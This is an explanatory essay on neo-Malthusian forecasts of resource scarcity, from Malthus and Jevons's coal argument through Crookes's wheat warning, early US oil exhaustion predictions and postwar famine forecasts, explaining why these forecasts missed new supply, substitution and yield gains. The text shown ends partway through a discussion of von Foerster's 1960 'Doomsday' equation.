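# Neo-Malthusian forecasts of resource scarcity and why they missed innovation and market responses

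## What neo-Malthusian forecasts claim, and how scarcity is measured

Neo-Malthusianism is the view that growth in population and consumption will outrun the earth's finite resources unless people deliberately limit it. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Later writers applied the same reasoning to coal, oil and metals, and many predicted when shortages would occur. Most of those dates have passed without the shortages. Economists mostly attribute this to new supplies, substitutes, more efficient use and slower population growth, though they disagree about how far these will prevent shortages in future, and for which resources.

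### Malthus's argument

Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected better institutions to bring human society close to perfection. He claimed that unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while food production grows at most arithmetically, increasing by the same amount in each period. He took the population rate from the United States, where land was plentiful and the population had doubled in about 25 years. He gave almost no argument for the rule about food. As Jason Crawford points out in Roots of Progress, a newsletter that advocates technological progress, Malthus could not conceive that Britain, after doubling its harvest in 25 years, might add more than the same amount in the next 25.

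Malthus put Britain's population at seven million and ran both rules forward for a century:

| Years from start | Unchecked population (millions) | People the food could support (millions) | Food per head (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 0.31 |

The 77 million people without food in the last row are hypothetical, since a population cannot exceed its food supply for long. Malthus concluded that something must always hold population down. In the first edition, these "checks" were misery (famine, war and disease) and vice, in which he included birth control. Later editions gave more weight to restraint, chiefly late marriage.

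The 25-year doubling of population matters less than it seems. If population grew by only 1% a year while food followed Malthus's rule, population would still overtake food after about 235 years, because steady percentage growth eventually exceeds growth by a fixed yearly amount. Malthus's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on his claim about food.

For the centuries before 1798 that claim was roughly right. Kates (1997), in *Population, Technology, and the Human Environment*, gives estimates that farming raised the world's population from about five million to five hundred million over eight thousand years. That is one doubling every 1,200 years, in a species that can double in 25. Kates and his colleagues also reconstructed the population of the Nile valley, the Tigris–Euphrates lowlands, the Basin of Mexico and the central Maya lowlands over thousands of years. In each region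 the population at least doubled and later fell by half or more, and in all but the Maya lowlands this happened twice. The reconstructions rely on evidence such as potsherds, house remains and tax records, so the levels are rough, and hunger did not necessarily cause the declines. Still, the general picture is that better farming led to more people but did little to raise their living standards, a pattern economists call the Malthusian trap.

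In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup offered a rival reading of the same history, arguing that crowding itself pushes farmers to adopt more productive methods. The demographer Ronald Lee, whose work Kates discusses, thinks her account is compatible with Malthus's. Both assume that each extra worker adds less to the harvest if farming methods don't change. Malthus adds that population responds to the food supply, and Boserup adds that methods respond to population. The main question in most of the later forecasts is also whether, and how reliably, invention responds to scarcity.

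Malthus published just as Britain was leaving the Malthusian trap. Neumayer (2000), in *Scarce or Abundant?*, a survey of the economics of natural resources, says Malthus missed both technical progress and a point the economist David Ricardo made in 1817. Ricardo argued that there is no fixed limit at which land runs out, because farmers can get the same food from worse acres by using more labour and materials.

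### Food forecasts and exhaustion forecasts

The first people to call themselves neo-Malthusians, in the later nineteenth century, campaigned for contraception, which Malthus might have disliked. The term now covers anyone who holds the view defined above. Forecasts in this tradition come in two kinds.

Some neo-Malthusian forecasts predict famine. Because fields yield a new harvest every year, forecasters use figures for land, yields and births to judge whether harvests can grow as fast as the population. Other forecasts predict the exhaustion of fuels and metals. For these, forecasters start with the stock in the ground and estimate how long it will last as it is mined. According to Kates, concern spread from farmland to energy and materials in the mid-nineteenth century, and to the capacity of air and water to absorb pollution in the twentieth.

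### Reserves, resources and reserve life

Most exhaustion forecasts start from reserves, the part of known deposits that companies could extract at a profit with today's prices and technology. Resources also include deposits that are undiscovered or too poor to mine profitably, as long as geologists think they exist in a form somebody might one day extract. Copper reserves can therefore grow without new discoveries if the price rises or a new process makes poor ore worth treating.

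Pratt and Brobst (1974), in *Mineral Resources*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), show how reserves depend on price. American copper reserves were 83 million short tons (a short ton is 907 kilograms) at 50 cents a pound, 114 million at 75 cents and 180 million at $2, though the rock was the same. Pratt and Brobst add that mining companies had reasons to under-report the ore they knew of, since they had competitors and some states taxed ore still in the ground.

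Companies also have little reason to look for more than they need. Drilling is expensive, and ore that a company proves today and mines in fifty years earns nothing in between. The appendix to the USGS's 2026 commodity summaries compares reserves to a working inventory, whose size depends on drilling costs, taxes, prices and demand. A supermarket also keeps a working inventory, which would last only a few days if deliveries stopped.

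Reserve life, in years, is reserves divided by current annual production. The example here is world copper, with 1970 output from a USGS historical series and 2025 figures from the agency's latest copper summary, *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026).

| Copper, world | 1970 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual production (million tons) | 6.6 | 23 |
| Reserves (million tons) | 280 | 980 |
| Reserve life (years) | 43 | 43 |

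Production and reserves both grew by a factor of three and a half, so reserve life ended where it began. It varied in between, standing at about 32 years in 1995, and the International Copper Study Group's *Long Term Availability of Copper* gives an average of 38 years since 1960. The 1970 production figure may be smelter output, which was about 7% below mine output in those years. Using mine output, the 1970 reserve life would be nearer 40 years.

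Meanwhile miners extracted about 712 million tons, two and a half times the 1970 reserves. For reserves to stand at 980 million tons after that, about 1.4 billion tons must have been added. Estimates of total copper resources, known and undiscovered, also grew, from 1.6 billion tons in 1970 to 5 billion in the most recent assessment, for 2015. The 2015 total includes 1.5 billion tons in known deposits and 3.5 billion undiscovered.

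Reserve life assumes level production, and forecasters often replace that with steady growth. If reserve life is *L* years and production grows at a rate *g* each year, the reserves last

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + gL)}{g}$$

years. Imagine a forecaster in 1970 who somehow knew that copper output would grow by an average of 2.3% a year until 2025. With *L* = 43 the formula gives about 30 years, so the copper runs out around 2000. Adding up the USGS's annual figures shows that miners had taken about 247 million tons by the end of 1999, and at that year's pace they passed 280 million in 2002. The forecaster would have been almost exactly right about consumption and completely wrong about exhaustion, because companies kept adding ore the whole time.

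Adding ore takes work and money, and it isn't guaranteed to keep pace with mining. A January review by S&P Global (2026) found that the ten largest copper producers added 134% of what they mined between 2015 and 2024. About 15% of the additions came from mines bought from other companies, which don't increase the world total. Without those purchases, the figure is still about 114%. But in an October note, S&P Global (2026) reported that more than 60% of the yearly increase in discovered copper came from deposits around existing mines, and warned that this could weaken the supply of future projects. Pratt and Brobst raised a similar concern in 1974, writing that a higher price alone would not turn resources into reserves and that the conversion would take enormous research efforts with long lead times.

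### Three ways to measure scarcity

Reserve life is one of several physical measures of scarcity, which are based on the tons in the ground or the richness of the ore. These measures leave out what people can do with poorer material. Neumayer calls it "utterly naive" to compare current use with current reserves and extrapolate. He cites the oil economist Morris Adelman, who considered the total amount of a mineral in the earth irrelevant because what matters is the cost of extracting it. Ore grade, the share of metal in the rock, can mislead in the same way. Crawford writes in Roots of Progress that copper ore fell from 12% metal or more in the eighteenth century to under 1% by the end of the twentieth, and that miners now move 16 times as much rock per ton of copper as in 1900. The price has stayed mostly flat because miners also became about 16 times more efficient at moving rock.

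Extraction cost, the labour and capital needed to produce a ton, captures changes that physical measures miss. It rises when miners work worse deposits and better technique does not make up the difference. Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse made it a central test in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963). But it reflects past conditions. An oil well can stay cheap to pump until shortly before it runs dry, and falling costs over the past fifty years do not directly show how much is left. The usual calculation also leaves out externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction, such as a village downstream of a mine's waste. Neumayer thinks energy is the only real limit in the long run, because with enough of it miners could work ever poorer ores. On that view, the cost of energy deserves more attention than the cost of any one metal.

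Price, the third measure, can reflect a shortage before it arrives, because owners who expect one have a reason to hold material back now, which raises the price. Raw prices mean little over long periods, so economists correct them in one of two ways. The real price corrects for general inflation. The wage-relative price divides the price by an hourly wage, which gives the work time needed to buy a unit of the material. If a pound of some metal goes from $1 to $4 while prices in general also quadruple and the hourly wage goes from $5 to $25, the real price stays the same, but the wage-relative price falls from 12 minutes of work to under 10.

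The two corrections measure different things, and authors on each side sometimes choose the one that suits them. The wage-relative price shows how easily a worker can afford the material. It can fall because workers have become more productive at everything else, even if nothing has changed in the mine. It is still useful for comparisons across very long periods. *Copper Resources in 1970*, a lecture to mining engineers, cites research by Arthur Brant that put the price of copper in the Middle East in 1840 BC at about $25 a pound in 1970 labour dollars. That was roughly forty times the 1970 American price of 58 cents, even though the ancient ore was far richer.

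Prices also move for reasons unrelated to geology. Copper on the New York exchange averaged a projected record of $4.80 a pound in 2025, and Flanagan reports that analysts attributed the rise mainly to uncertainty over US import tariffs. In London the average was $4.40. A price can also be too low if it leaves out an externality. Some things have no price because nobody owns them, so prices can't measure their scarcity.

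### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

In 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon wrote that "the copper supply of the world will last hardly a score of years" (quoted in Roots of Progress). This forecast was unconditional and gave a rough date, so anyone could check it. Miners produced 1.36 million tons of copper in 1924 and 2.52 million in 1944.

A conditional forecast says what will happen if something else holds. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book based on the computer model World3, forecast a "desperate land shortage" before 2000 if population kept growing at the same rate and the land needed per person stayed at its 1972 level. Cereal yields have since doubled, so the second condition did not hold, and the absence of a shortage by 2000 does not refute the forecast. The book also states that its model could not make exact predictions. Defenders of failed forecasts often rely on such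 wording, sometimes fairly. Malthus's ratios are also conditional, since they describe unchecked population growth. So is a reserve life, which is the number of years reserves would last if production stayed level and nothing were added to them.

A conditional forecast is worth acting on only if its condition is likely to hold when people ignore the warning. "If yields never rise, the land will run out" is true but nearly useless if yields were going to rise anyway. When a predicted shortage fails to arrive, it helps to ask why the condition didn't hold. If governments or families cut back because of the warning, the forecaster can claim some credit. If farmers and mining companies raised supply for their own reasons, the forecaster misjudged the world, however careful the wording. The second outcome is especially awkward for neo-Malthusians, because their central claim is that shortage will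 come unless people deliberately limit growth.

Neumayer points out that optimists who conclude from the failed forecasts that there is nothing to worry about are also extrapolating a past trend, and that the past is a poor guide when circumstances change.

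## Coal, wheat and oil: exhaustion forecasts from 1865 to 1930

The first famous forecast about a mineral concerned British coal. It was conditional, but many readers took it for a prophecy. Similar forecasts about wheat and American oil followed over the next half-century.

### Jevons and British coal

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that Britain would lose its industrial lead because its coal would become expensive. In the preface to the second edition he called the mines "literally inexhaustible", since he expected coal to get more expensive as the mines got deeper but never to run out entirely. Britain's ironworks, railways and cotton mills had grown up on cheap coal, and Jevons worried that once it became expensive, manufacturers would do better in countries with fresh coalfields.

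Jevons had only ten years of reliable figures for British coal output. The Mining Record Office began collecting returns in 1854, and its totals were almost twice what some statisticians had been publishing. Output rose from 64.7 million tons in 1854 to 86.3 million in 1863 (a British ton is 1,016 kilograms). Jevons measured growth between 1854 and 1861 because both were boom years, got 3.7% a year, and used 3.5%. To check this rate, he projected it back to 1801 and got 10.2 million tons, close to the geologist Edward Hull's guess of 10 million. For the amount of coal left, he used Hull's estimate of 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface, when the deepest British mine reached about 2,500 feet.

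At the 1861 output of 83.6 million tons a year, the British coal stock that Jevons assumed would last about a thousand years. If output grew by 3.5% a year, it would last about 104 years. With growth like that, the size of the stock has little effect on how long it lasts, as Jevons saw. He wrote that half as much coal again would put off the climax of British growth by perhaps a generation, but on his own figures it would add about twelve years.

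Jevons also worked out figures for each decade, assuming steady growth. The table compares some of them with output in *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

| Year | Output at 3.5% growth (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | about 190 |

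The last actual figure is approximate. According to the UK government's *Coal 2013* (2013), deep mines produced 217 million tonnes in 1954, and their output then fell by an average of 2.6% a year until 1983. At that rate, they produced about 180 million tonnes in 1961. Surface mines added a little more.

Two Royal Commissions on the coal supply, appointed in 1866 and 1901, treated these large numbers as Jevons's prediction and discounted his argument because output fell short of them. A. W. Flux, an economist who edited the third edition of Jevons's book in 1906, thought this unfair. Jevons had drawn up the table to show that such growth could not last, and had said so in the text. He concluded that growth must slow noticeably within a century. It slowed to about 2% a year within twenty years.

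Flux was right about the table, but Jevons also made unconditional claims, and those are a better test of his judgement. He thought that nothing would replace coal on equal terms, that Britain could not import it, and that burning it more efficiently would only use it up faster.

Jevons examined the possible substitutes for coal thoroughly. He thought wind was too irregular for factories, and wrote that the Dowlais ironworks alone would have needed a thousand large windmills. Growing enough wood to match the coal would have taken forests two and a half times the area of the United Kingdom. He considered using windmills to make hydrogen from water, but reasonably objected that hydrogen takes up far too much space for the heat it gives. Electricity, he pointed out, moves power but is not a source of it. He gave petroleum only one paragraph, in which he asked "What is Petroleum but the Essence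 of Coal" and noted that it cost about £15 a ton, more than thirty times the price of good coal at Newcastle. He believed that its natural supply was much smaller than coal's, and that anyone who wanted more would have to distil it from coal.

Jevons called importing coal "a commercial impossibility and absurdity". He calculated that Britain would need about 1,200 ships the size of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the time, to replace the coal it was then using. American coal would cost eight to twelve times as much as British coal did, and he expected manufacturers to move to America long before prices rose that far. His most general argument also covered new energy sources. He allowed that somebody might one day collect the energy of sunbeams, but saw no reason why Britain should have a larger share of it than its rivals.

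British coal output peaked and then declined, as he expected. It reached 287 million tons in 1913 and fell to 120 thousand tonnes in 2025, according to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026), an annual digest of energy statistics. But the country did not use up its coal. If British miners had matched the 1913 record every year from 1861 to 2025, they would have dug about 47 billion tons, well under Hull's estimate of 83 billion.

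Britain did largely what Jevons had ruled out and replaced coal with oil, natural gas, nuclear power and renewables. Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019) traces coal's share of British energy from around 90% in 1950 to almost half in 1970 and less than 3% by 2023. Since 2001 Britain has imported more coal than it mined, and its last deep mine closed in 2015. After the North Sea discoveries, the country was a net exporter of energy for part of the 1980s and 1990s, according to Roots of Progress.

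Jevons's predictions for the British economy had more mixed results. He expected Britain to lose its industrial supremacy to countries with more coal, and it did. Flux recorded that the United States had passed Britain in coal output in 1899 and that Germany might do so within about twenty years. Jevons also thought that Britain's "happy progressive condition" would end when cheap coal did, but incomes kept rising throughout the decline of the mines. He advised paying off the national debt while the money was coming in, but Flux observed that by 1906 the debt was nearly back to its 1865 level.

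### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Jevons's argument about efficiency has lasted longer than his forecast. He argued that better engines and furnaces would increase coal use, while many people in the 1860s expected them to save coal. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use with lower consumption. By his figures, the steam engine had become at least ten times as efficient in under a century, and coal use had soared because each improvement made steam power worth using in more places. Early engines burned so much fuel that few mines could afford them. After Thomas Newcomen, John Smeaton and James Watt reduced fuel use, the owners of mines, mills and ships all wanted engines.

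A little algebra shows when this happens. Suppose an engine gets *e* units of work from a ton of coal that costs *p*. A unit of work then costs *p/e* in fuel. Suppose also that fuel is the whole cost of the work, and that each 1% fall in that cost raises the amount of work people want by about *η*%. At a constant coal price, total coal use is proportional to

$$e^{\,\eta-1}$$

If *η* is above one, a more efficient engine raises coal use. Jevons described this case, which economists call the Jevons paradox. If *η* is 0.5, doubling the efficiency cuts coal use by about 29%, compared with the 50% an engineer might have expected. Economists call the missing part of the saving the rebound effect.

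Jevons's best example was Scottish iron. Ironmasters there cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount, and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown at least thirtyfold. The example doesn't isolate the effect of efficiency, because railways were also increasing demand for iron and would have done so even with the old furnaces.

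The paradox also depends on large unmet demand. In 1800, most of the possible uses of steam power were still undeveloped. Flux suggested that growth in coal output slowed after 1865 partly because steam had already spread through industry and transport, so coal only had to keep pace with ordinary growth. Economists who study driving and home heating in rich countries mostly find rebounds well below 100%, so efficiency does save fuel there, though less than simple calculations suggest. Jevons was probably right about his own century but wrong to state the paradox as a general rule.

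### Crookes and the wheat shortage of 1931

In September 1898 the chemist Sir William Crookes, in his *Address of the President before the British Association*, warned Britain's main scientific society of a wheat shortage, saying that all civilised nations "stand in deadly peril of not having enough to eat". The Spectator, a weekly magazine, compared him with Jevons within days. Crookes counted 371 million "bread-eaters" in 1871 and 516.5 million in 1898, nearly all of them white. He regarded rice and maize as inferior foods and feared that without enough wheat "the great Caucasian race" would lose its place in the world. He considered only wheat because of this belief, though his arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

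Crookes estimated that bread-eaters needed 2,324 million bushels of wheat a year, or 4.5 bushels each, including seed. The last harvest had been 1,921 million bushels. Farmers were growing wheat on 163 million acres, with an average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre. Crookes then examined how much land each wheat country could add. He argued that the United States had no prairie left and would be importing wheat within a generation. In his view, Siberia was too cold, Russia could export only because its peasants went hungry, and people greatly overrated Argentina's potential. He also dismissed a claim that Canada had 500 million acres of profitable wheat land.

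Crookes estimated that the world could add 100 million acres of wheat, which would produce 1,270 million bushels at the average yield. About a fifth of that would cover the shortfall he already saw. The rest would feed about 230 million more people, and at the growth rate of the time the population would increase by that many by 1931.

After that date only higher yields could help, and these depended on nitrogen. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but most can use it only when it is "fixed", or combined with other elements, as in ammonia or nitrate. At Rothamsted, an English research farm, John Lawes and Henry Gilbert had grown wheat on the same field for 13 years without fertiliser and got 11.9 bushels an acre. For the next 13 years they added sodium nitrate and other minerals and got 36.4. Crookes calculated that about 23 pounds of nitrate produced one extra bushel. To raise the world's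 yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre, farmers would need 12 million tons of nitrate a year.

The only large natural source of nitrate was a strip of desert in northern Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons a year. Local experts expected the good material to last 20 to 30 years. Crookes allowed 50 years for the good and poor grades together, but calculated that extracting an extra 12 million tons a year would exhaust them in four. He also considered other sources of nitrogen, but gasworks produced too little ammonia, guano was nearly gone, clover could not be grown often enough on the same land, and nobody had a good way of recovering nitrogen from sewage.

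Unlike Jevons, he then proposed a solution. "It is the chemist who must come to the rescue", he said, by turning nitrogen from the air into fertilizer. The air above every square yard of ground contains seven tons of it. He suggested using an electric arc, which makes nitrogen burn in air. From a small experiment by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, he estimated that a ton of nitrate made this way would cost £26 with electricity from steam engines but only £5 with power from Niagara Falls, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate.

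### The Haber–Bosch process

The method that eventually won was a different one. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed the chemical company BASF a small apparatus that made ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen. Carl Bosch, a BASF engineer, led the work of turning it into an industry, and the first factory opened at Oppau in 1913, fifteen years after Crookes's address. The reaction is

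$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightleftharpoons 2NH_3}$$

It runs in both directions, and the conditions that favour ammonia are awkward to combine. Four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure helps. The reaction also gives off heat, so a low temperature helps, but in the cold it is far too slow, because the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule hold together very tightly. Haber and Bosch settled on a compromise, which plants still use in much the same form:

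1. Steam reacts with hot coke, or today usually with natural gas, to give hydrogen. The nitrogen comes from air.
2. The plant cleans the gases, because traces of sulphur and carbon monoxide would spoil the catalyst.
3. Compressors raise the mixture to around 200 times atmospheric pressure, and it passes at 400–500°C over a catalyst made mostly of iron, which speeds up the reaction.
4. Only about 15% of the gas reacts on each pass. Cooling turns the ammonia into a liquid, the plant draws it off, and the remaining gas goes round again.
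5. Other plants turn the ammonia into fertilisers such as urea and ammonium nitrate.

Much of the difficulty was in the equipment, because hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into the steel reactors and made them brittle until they burst. Bosch solved this by lining them with soft iron and drilling small holes in the outer wall to let the hydrogen escape. His colleague Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of tests to find a substitute for Haber's catalyst, osmium, which was far too rare.

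Farmers now apply more than 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year. Crookes's 12 million tons of nitrate would have contained about 2 million tons of nitrogen. Researchers usually estimate that 40% to 50% of the world's population depends on synthetic nitrogen. They add up the nitrogen in the world's harvests, subtract what soil, manure and legumes could supply, and work out how many people the remainder feeds. The share depends on diet, since people who eat less meat need smaller harvests. Much of the benefit came after 1945, with crop varieties bred to use heavy doses of fertiliser.

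### Did the warning defeat itself?

A forecast is self-defeating if it helps to cause the response that makes it false. Crookes's warning may be an example. He said the world would run short of wheat unless chemists fixed nitrogen. Chemists then fixed nitrogen, and the world did not run short. That sequence alone is weak evidence that his warning helped, since chemists might have done the same work without him.

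Good evidence that a warning averted a shortage would include letters, patents or company papers from the time in which the people who responded gave the warning as a reason. Their work should have started or sped up after the warning, and it should be hard to explain by anything else, such as a high price that would have attracted inventors anyway. The response must also be what prevented the shortage by the forecast date.

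Crookes's warning about wheat was fairly well publicised, but the evidence that it prompted the search for synthetic fertiliser is weaker. Chemists could hardly have missed the warning, and *The Wheat Problem* (Crookes 1917) reached its third edition when wartime Britain was anxious about food. But Crookes himself said in 1898 that people had been trying to fix nitrogen "for years past", some with partial success. They had other reasons to try, since nitrate was expensive and the market was enormous. Germany also had a military reason to want its own supply, because explosives need fixed nitrogen and an enemy navy could cut off imports from Chile. Roots of Progress attributes the search for synthetic fertiliser to the approaching exhaustion of natural supplies, which could have motivated chemists without Crookes's speech.

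Crookes had expected the world's wheat land to be fully occupied and only just sufficient by 1931. That year the world had too much wheat, and prices had collapsed. Haber–Bosch fertiliser had little to do with the surplus. American yields were around 14 bushels an acre, hardly better than a generation earlier, and the United States was still an exporter. Most of the extra wheat came from extra land. Canadian farmers alone were sowing about 25 million acres. New railways had reached the prairies, plant breeders had produced wheats that ripened before the frost, and tractors were replacing horses, whose feed had taken up a good deal of farmland.

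Crookes made the same mistake about land that other forecasters made about ore. The area fit for wheat depends on seed, machines, transport and price, much as a mineral reserve does. He was right that nitrogen would limit yields in the long run and that Chile could not supply enough, and his warning may have sped up some chemists' work. But the shortage he forecast for 1931 would not have occurred even without Haber's synthesis of ammonia.

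### American oil

Pessimism about oil began almost as soon as the industry did. In 1885 the state geologist of Pennsylvania called it "a temporary and vanishing phenomenon". In 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt invited the state governors to the White House to discuss the exhaustion of fossil fuels and other resources, and then asked the US Geological Survey for its first assessment of the country's oil. According to the writer Charles Mann, quoted in Roots of Progress, the Survey reported in 1909 that if output kept growing at its current rate, it would soon begin a marked decline and reach zero about 1935. The Survey repeated the warning for almost twenty years.

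Other forecasts gave different dates. Gizmodo's *Oil and Gas Will Eventually be Exhausted (1909)* describes a newspaper report from that July in which the Survey expected oil to run out by 1939. *Conservation Of National Resources*, a survey of American minerals from the same period, put the known supply at 15 to 20 billion barrels and did not expect it to last beyond the middle of the century. The date depends on the growth rate of output. At the 1910 rate of 210 million barrels a year, 15 to 20 billion barrels would have lasted 70 to 95 years. But output had been growing by almost 13% a year since 1900, and if that had continued, the oil would have run out between about 1929 and 1932.

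Output never grew that fast again for long, but it still grew a great deal. By the end of 1936 Americans had pumped roughly 16 or 17 billion barrels since the 1909 assessment, which was within the range estimated for the entire known supply. As with copper, the forecasters were about right on consumption. But in 1935 and 1936, when the wells should have been dry or nearly so, the country produced 2 billion barrels, according to the newspaper report *Underground Oil Reserves Reported Ample for Years*. Proved reserves stood at 13 billion barrels and were still rising.

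The most careful warning came from David White, the Survey's chief geologist. In *The Unmined Supply of Petroleum in the United States*, White (1919) put past production at 4.6 billion barrels and the amount left at 6.74 billion. He thought the eventual total "should not very greatly exceed" this estimate. He also recognized that people cannot find and pump oil as fast as they like, a limit that reserve-life calculations leave out. Output would therefore peak long before the oil ran out and then decline for perhaps 75 years. White expected the peak "probably within five and possibly within two years". The geologist M. King Hubbert later built a forecasting method on a similar idea.

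Output instead doubled between 1918 and 1924. By about the end of 1928, Americans had pumped more than White's 6.74 billion barrels, and in 1929 they produced a record 1,007 million.

People in the early 1920s had reason to worry about oil. According to *1950 US Crude Petroleum Reserve Productive Capacity* (1950), proved reserves grew by only 20% in the six years in which output doubled. Reserve life, which is proved reserves divided by annual output, therefore fell from about 16 years to between 10 and 11. President Calvin Coolidge created the Federal Oil Conservation Board in 1924, and Time later reported the board's finding that only six years' supply was in sight. The board put proved reserves at 4.5 billion barrels in 1926, so the six years were a reserve life, which newspapers could easily mistake for the time left before oil ran out. Mann found more than a thousand newspaper articles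 from the 1920s that predicted an oil crisis, famine or shortage. Some mentioned that oil executives were baffled by the alarm.

Drillers then found far more oil than the market could absorb. *Review of the Petroleum Industry in the United States* (Soyster, 1934), a report for the Survey, describes how the Seminole field in Oklahoma peaked in 1928 and was followed by Oklahoma City and, in late 1930, by East Texas, the largest field the American industry had ever found. Proved reserves rose from 4.5 billion barrels in 1926 to 12 billion in 1933. The country also pumped about 6 billion barrels in between, so drillers must have added nearly 14 billion, three times the 1926 figure. The price of East Texas oil fell for a time to 10 cents a barrel, and producers who had heard for years about a coming oil famine were now trying to agree on how to limit output. In 1930 a newspaper article, *The Vital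 Spirit*, reviewed twenty years of forecasts under the line "Again the petrol prophets err".

The warnings may have had some effect, since White had urged American companies to buy concessions abroad and many did. But high prices are a simpler explanation for the drilling at home. Soyster gives an average price for oil from the central states of 58 cents a barrel in 1915 and $3.30 in 1920, enough of a rise to send people looking in unlikely places. Columbus Joiner, who made the East Texas discovery, was an independent driller working on borrowed money in an area that most company geologists had dismissed.

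Soyster was still worried in 1934, only a few years after the glut began. He wrote that reserves were "indeed limited" whether the true figure was 12 billion barrels or 39 billion, the highest estimate he cited, and that California's known reserves looked inadequate for heavy use over a long period. He also had a better argument, which didn't depend on predicting when oil would run out. When a new field was discovered, rival owners drilled as fast as they could and wasted the underground gas pressure that pushes oil to the surface, so many fields produced less oil in total than they would have with careful development. Poor property rules caused this waste, and large discoveries made it worse.

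### Betting on scarcity

Some people invested on the basis of these forecasts. In the early days of Pennsylvania oil, the future steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and his partner William Coleman dug a pool to hold 100,000 barrels. They planned to wait until the wells ran dry and then sell the oil at $10 a barrel, for a million dollars. The pool leaked, the wells kept flowing, and they gave up after losing many thousands of barrels.

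Bosch made a much larger bet in the 1920s, when he was running IG Farben, the chemical group that had absorbed BASF. He expected oil to become scarce, and his engineers knew how to handle hydrogen at high pressure, so the company bought the chemist Friedrich Bergius's process for turning coal into petrol. Coal contains much less hydrogen than petrol, so the process adds more by heating powdered coal and oil with hydrogen at hundreds of times atmospheric pressure. The company began production at Leuna in 1927.

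The chemistry worked, but synthetic petrol cost several times as much as imported petrol, and the gap widened after discoveries in Oklahoma and Texas lowered the price of oil. IG Farben kept the plant going, and in December 1933 it signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed the price. The scheme had failed as a bet on geological scarcity years before the Second World War, when Germany could not import enough oil and relied heavily on synthetic fuel.

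## Famine forecasts from 1948 to 1975 and the rise in crop yields

After the Second World War, forecasters again predicted food shortages. Much of Europe and Asia was hungry, and vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides were cutting death rates in poor countries while birth rates stayed high. Unlike Crookes, who had counted only people who ate wheat, these forecasters counted everyone, and by the late 1960s some were giving dates for famines they expected to kill hundreds of millions.

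### From *Road to Survival* to *The Population Bomb*

In 1948 two American conservationists published bestsellers about soil and population. The ecologist William Vogt wrote *Road to Survival*, and Henry Fairfield Osborn, the president of the New York Zoological Society, wrote *Our Plundered Planet*. Vogt took the idea of carrying capacity, the number of animals a piece of land can feed without damage, and applied it to people. He wrote it as C = B : E, where B is the most the land could produce and E is everything that holds production down, such as drought. The formula has no units, so it can't give a date. Vogt warned that famine might return to London, but British farmers now get about three times as much wheat from an acre as they did then.

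Osborn reckoned that a minimum adequate diet took about 2.5 acres of average land per person, and that the world had less than two. The world now has about half an acre of cropland per person, and a much smaller share of people go hungry. The 2.5-acre figure held only at 1948 yields, so Osborn repeated Crookes's mistake about land.

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, argued that poor countries could not raise their harvests in time and that the United States, the only country with a large surplus, could not feed them all. They proposed that the United States sort these countries as army doctors sort the wounded. They classed Haiti, Egypt and India as countries that "can't be saved" and should get nothing, and Libya and The Gambia as "walking wounded" that would survive without help. The food should go to countries like Pakistan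 and Tunisia. The proposal was fairly close to official thinking. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson had held back wheat from India to push its government into farm reform and a more vigorous family planning programme.

The best-known forecast came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies. *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) opened with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote the book with his wife Anne, though the publisher printed only his name. They drew on Vogt and Osborn, according to *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, an assessment by environmental historians. The book had sold more than two million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the general public. Paul Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times.

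On the first page of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He also wrote that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980". These forecasts are unconditional and dated. The book also sets out three scenarios, and even in the most hopeful one, as many as half a billion people starve.

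Some of the numbers that critics quote against Ehrlich come from outside his book. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, says he forecast that 65 million Americans would die in the 1970s. That figure comes from a 1970 magazine piece that he wrote as an imaginary look back from the year 2000, and it refers to the 1980s. As a scenario, even a lurid one, the piece is weaker evidence against him than the first page of his book.

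### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in the *Science* article *Doomsday*, argued that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. They predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

For most animals, crowding slows growth. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two colleagues thought people might be different, because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at mastering its surroundings. (Boserup's argument about crowded farmers, five years later, was similar in spirit.) They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population *N*:

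$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k}$$

The solution is

$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

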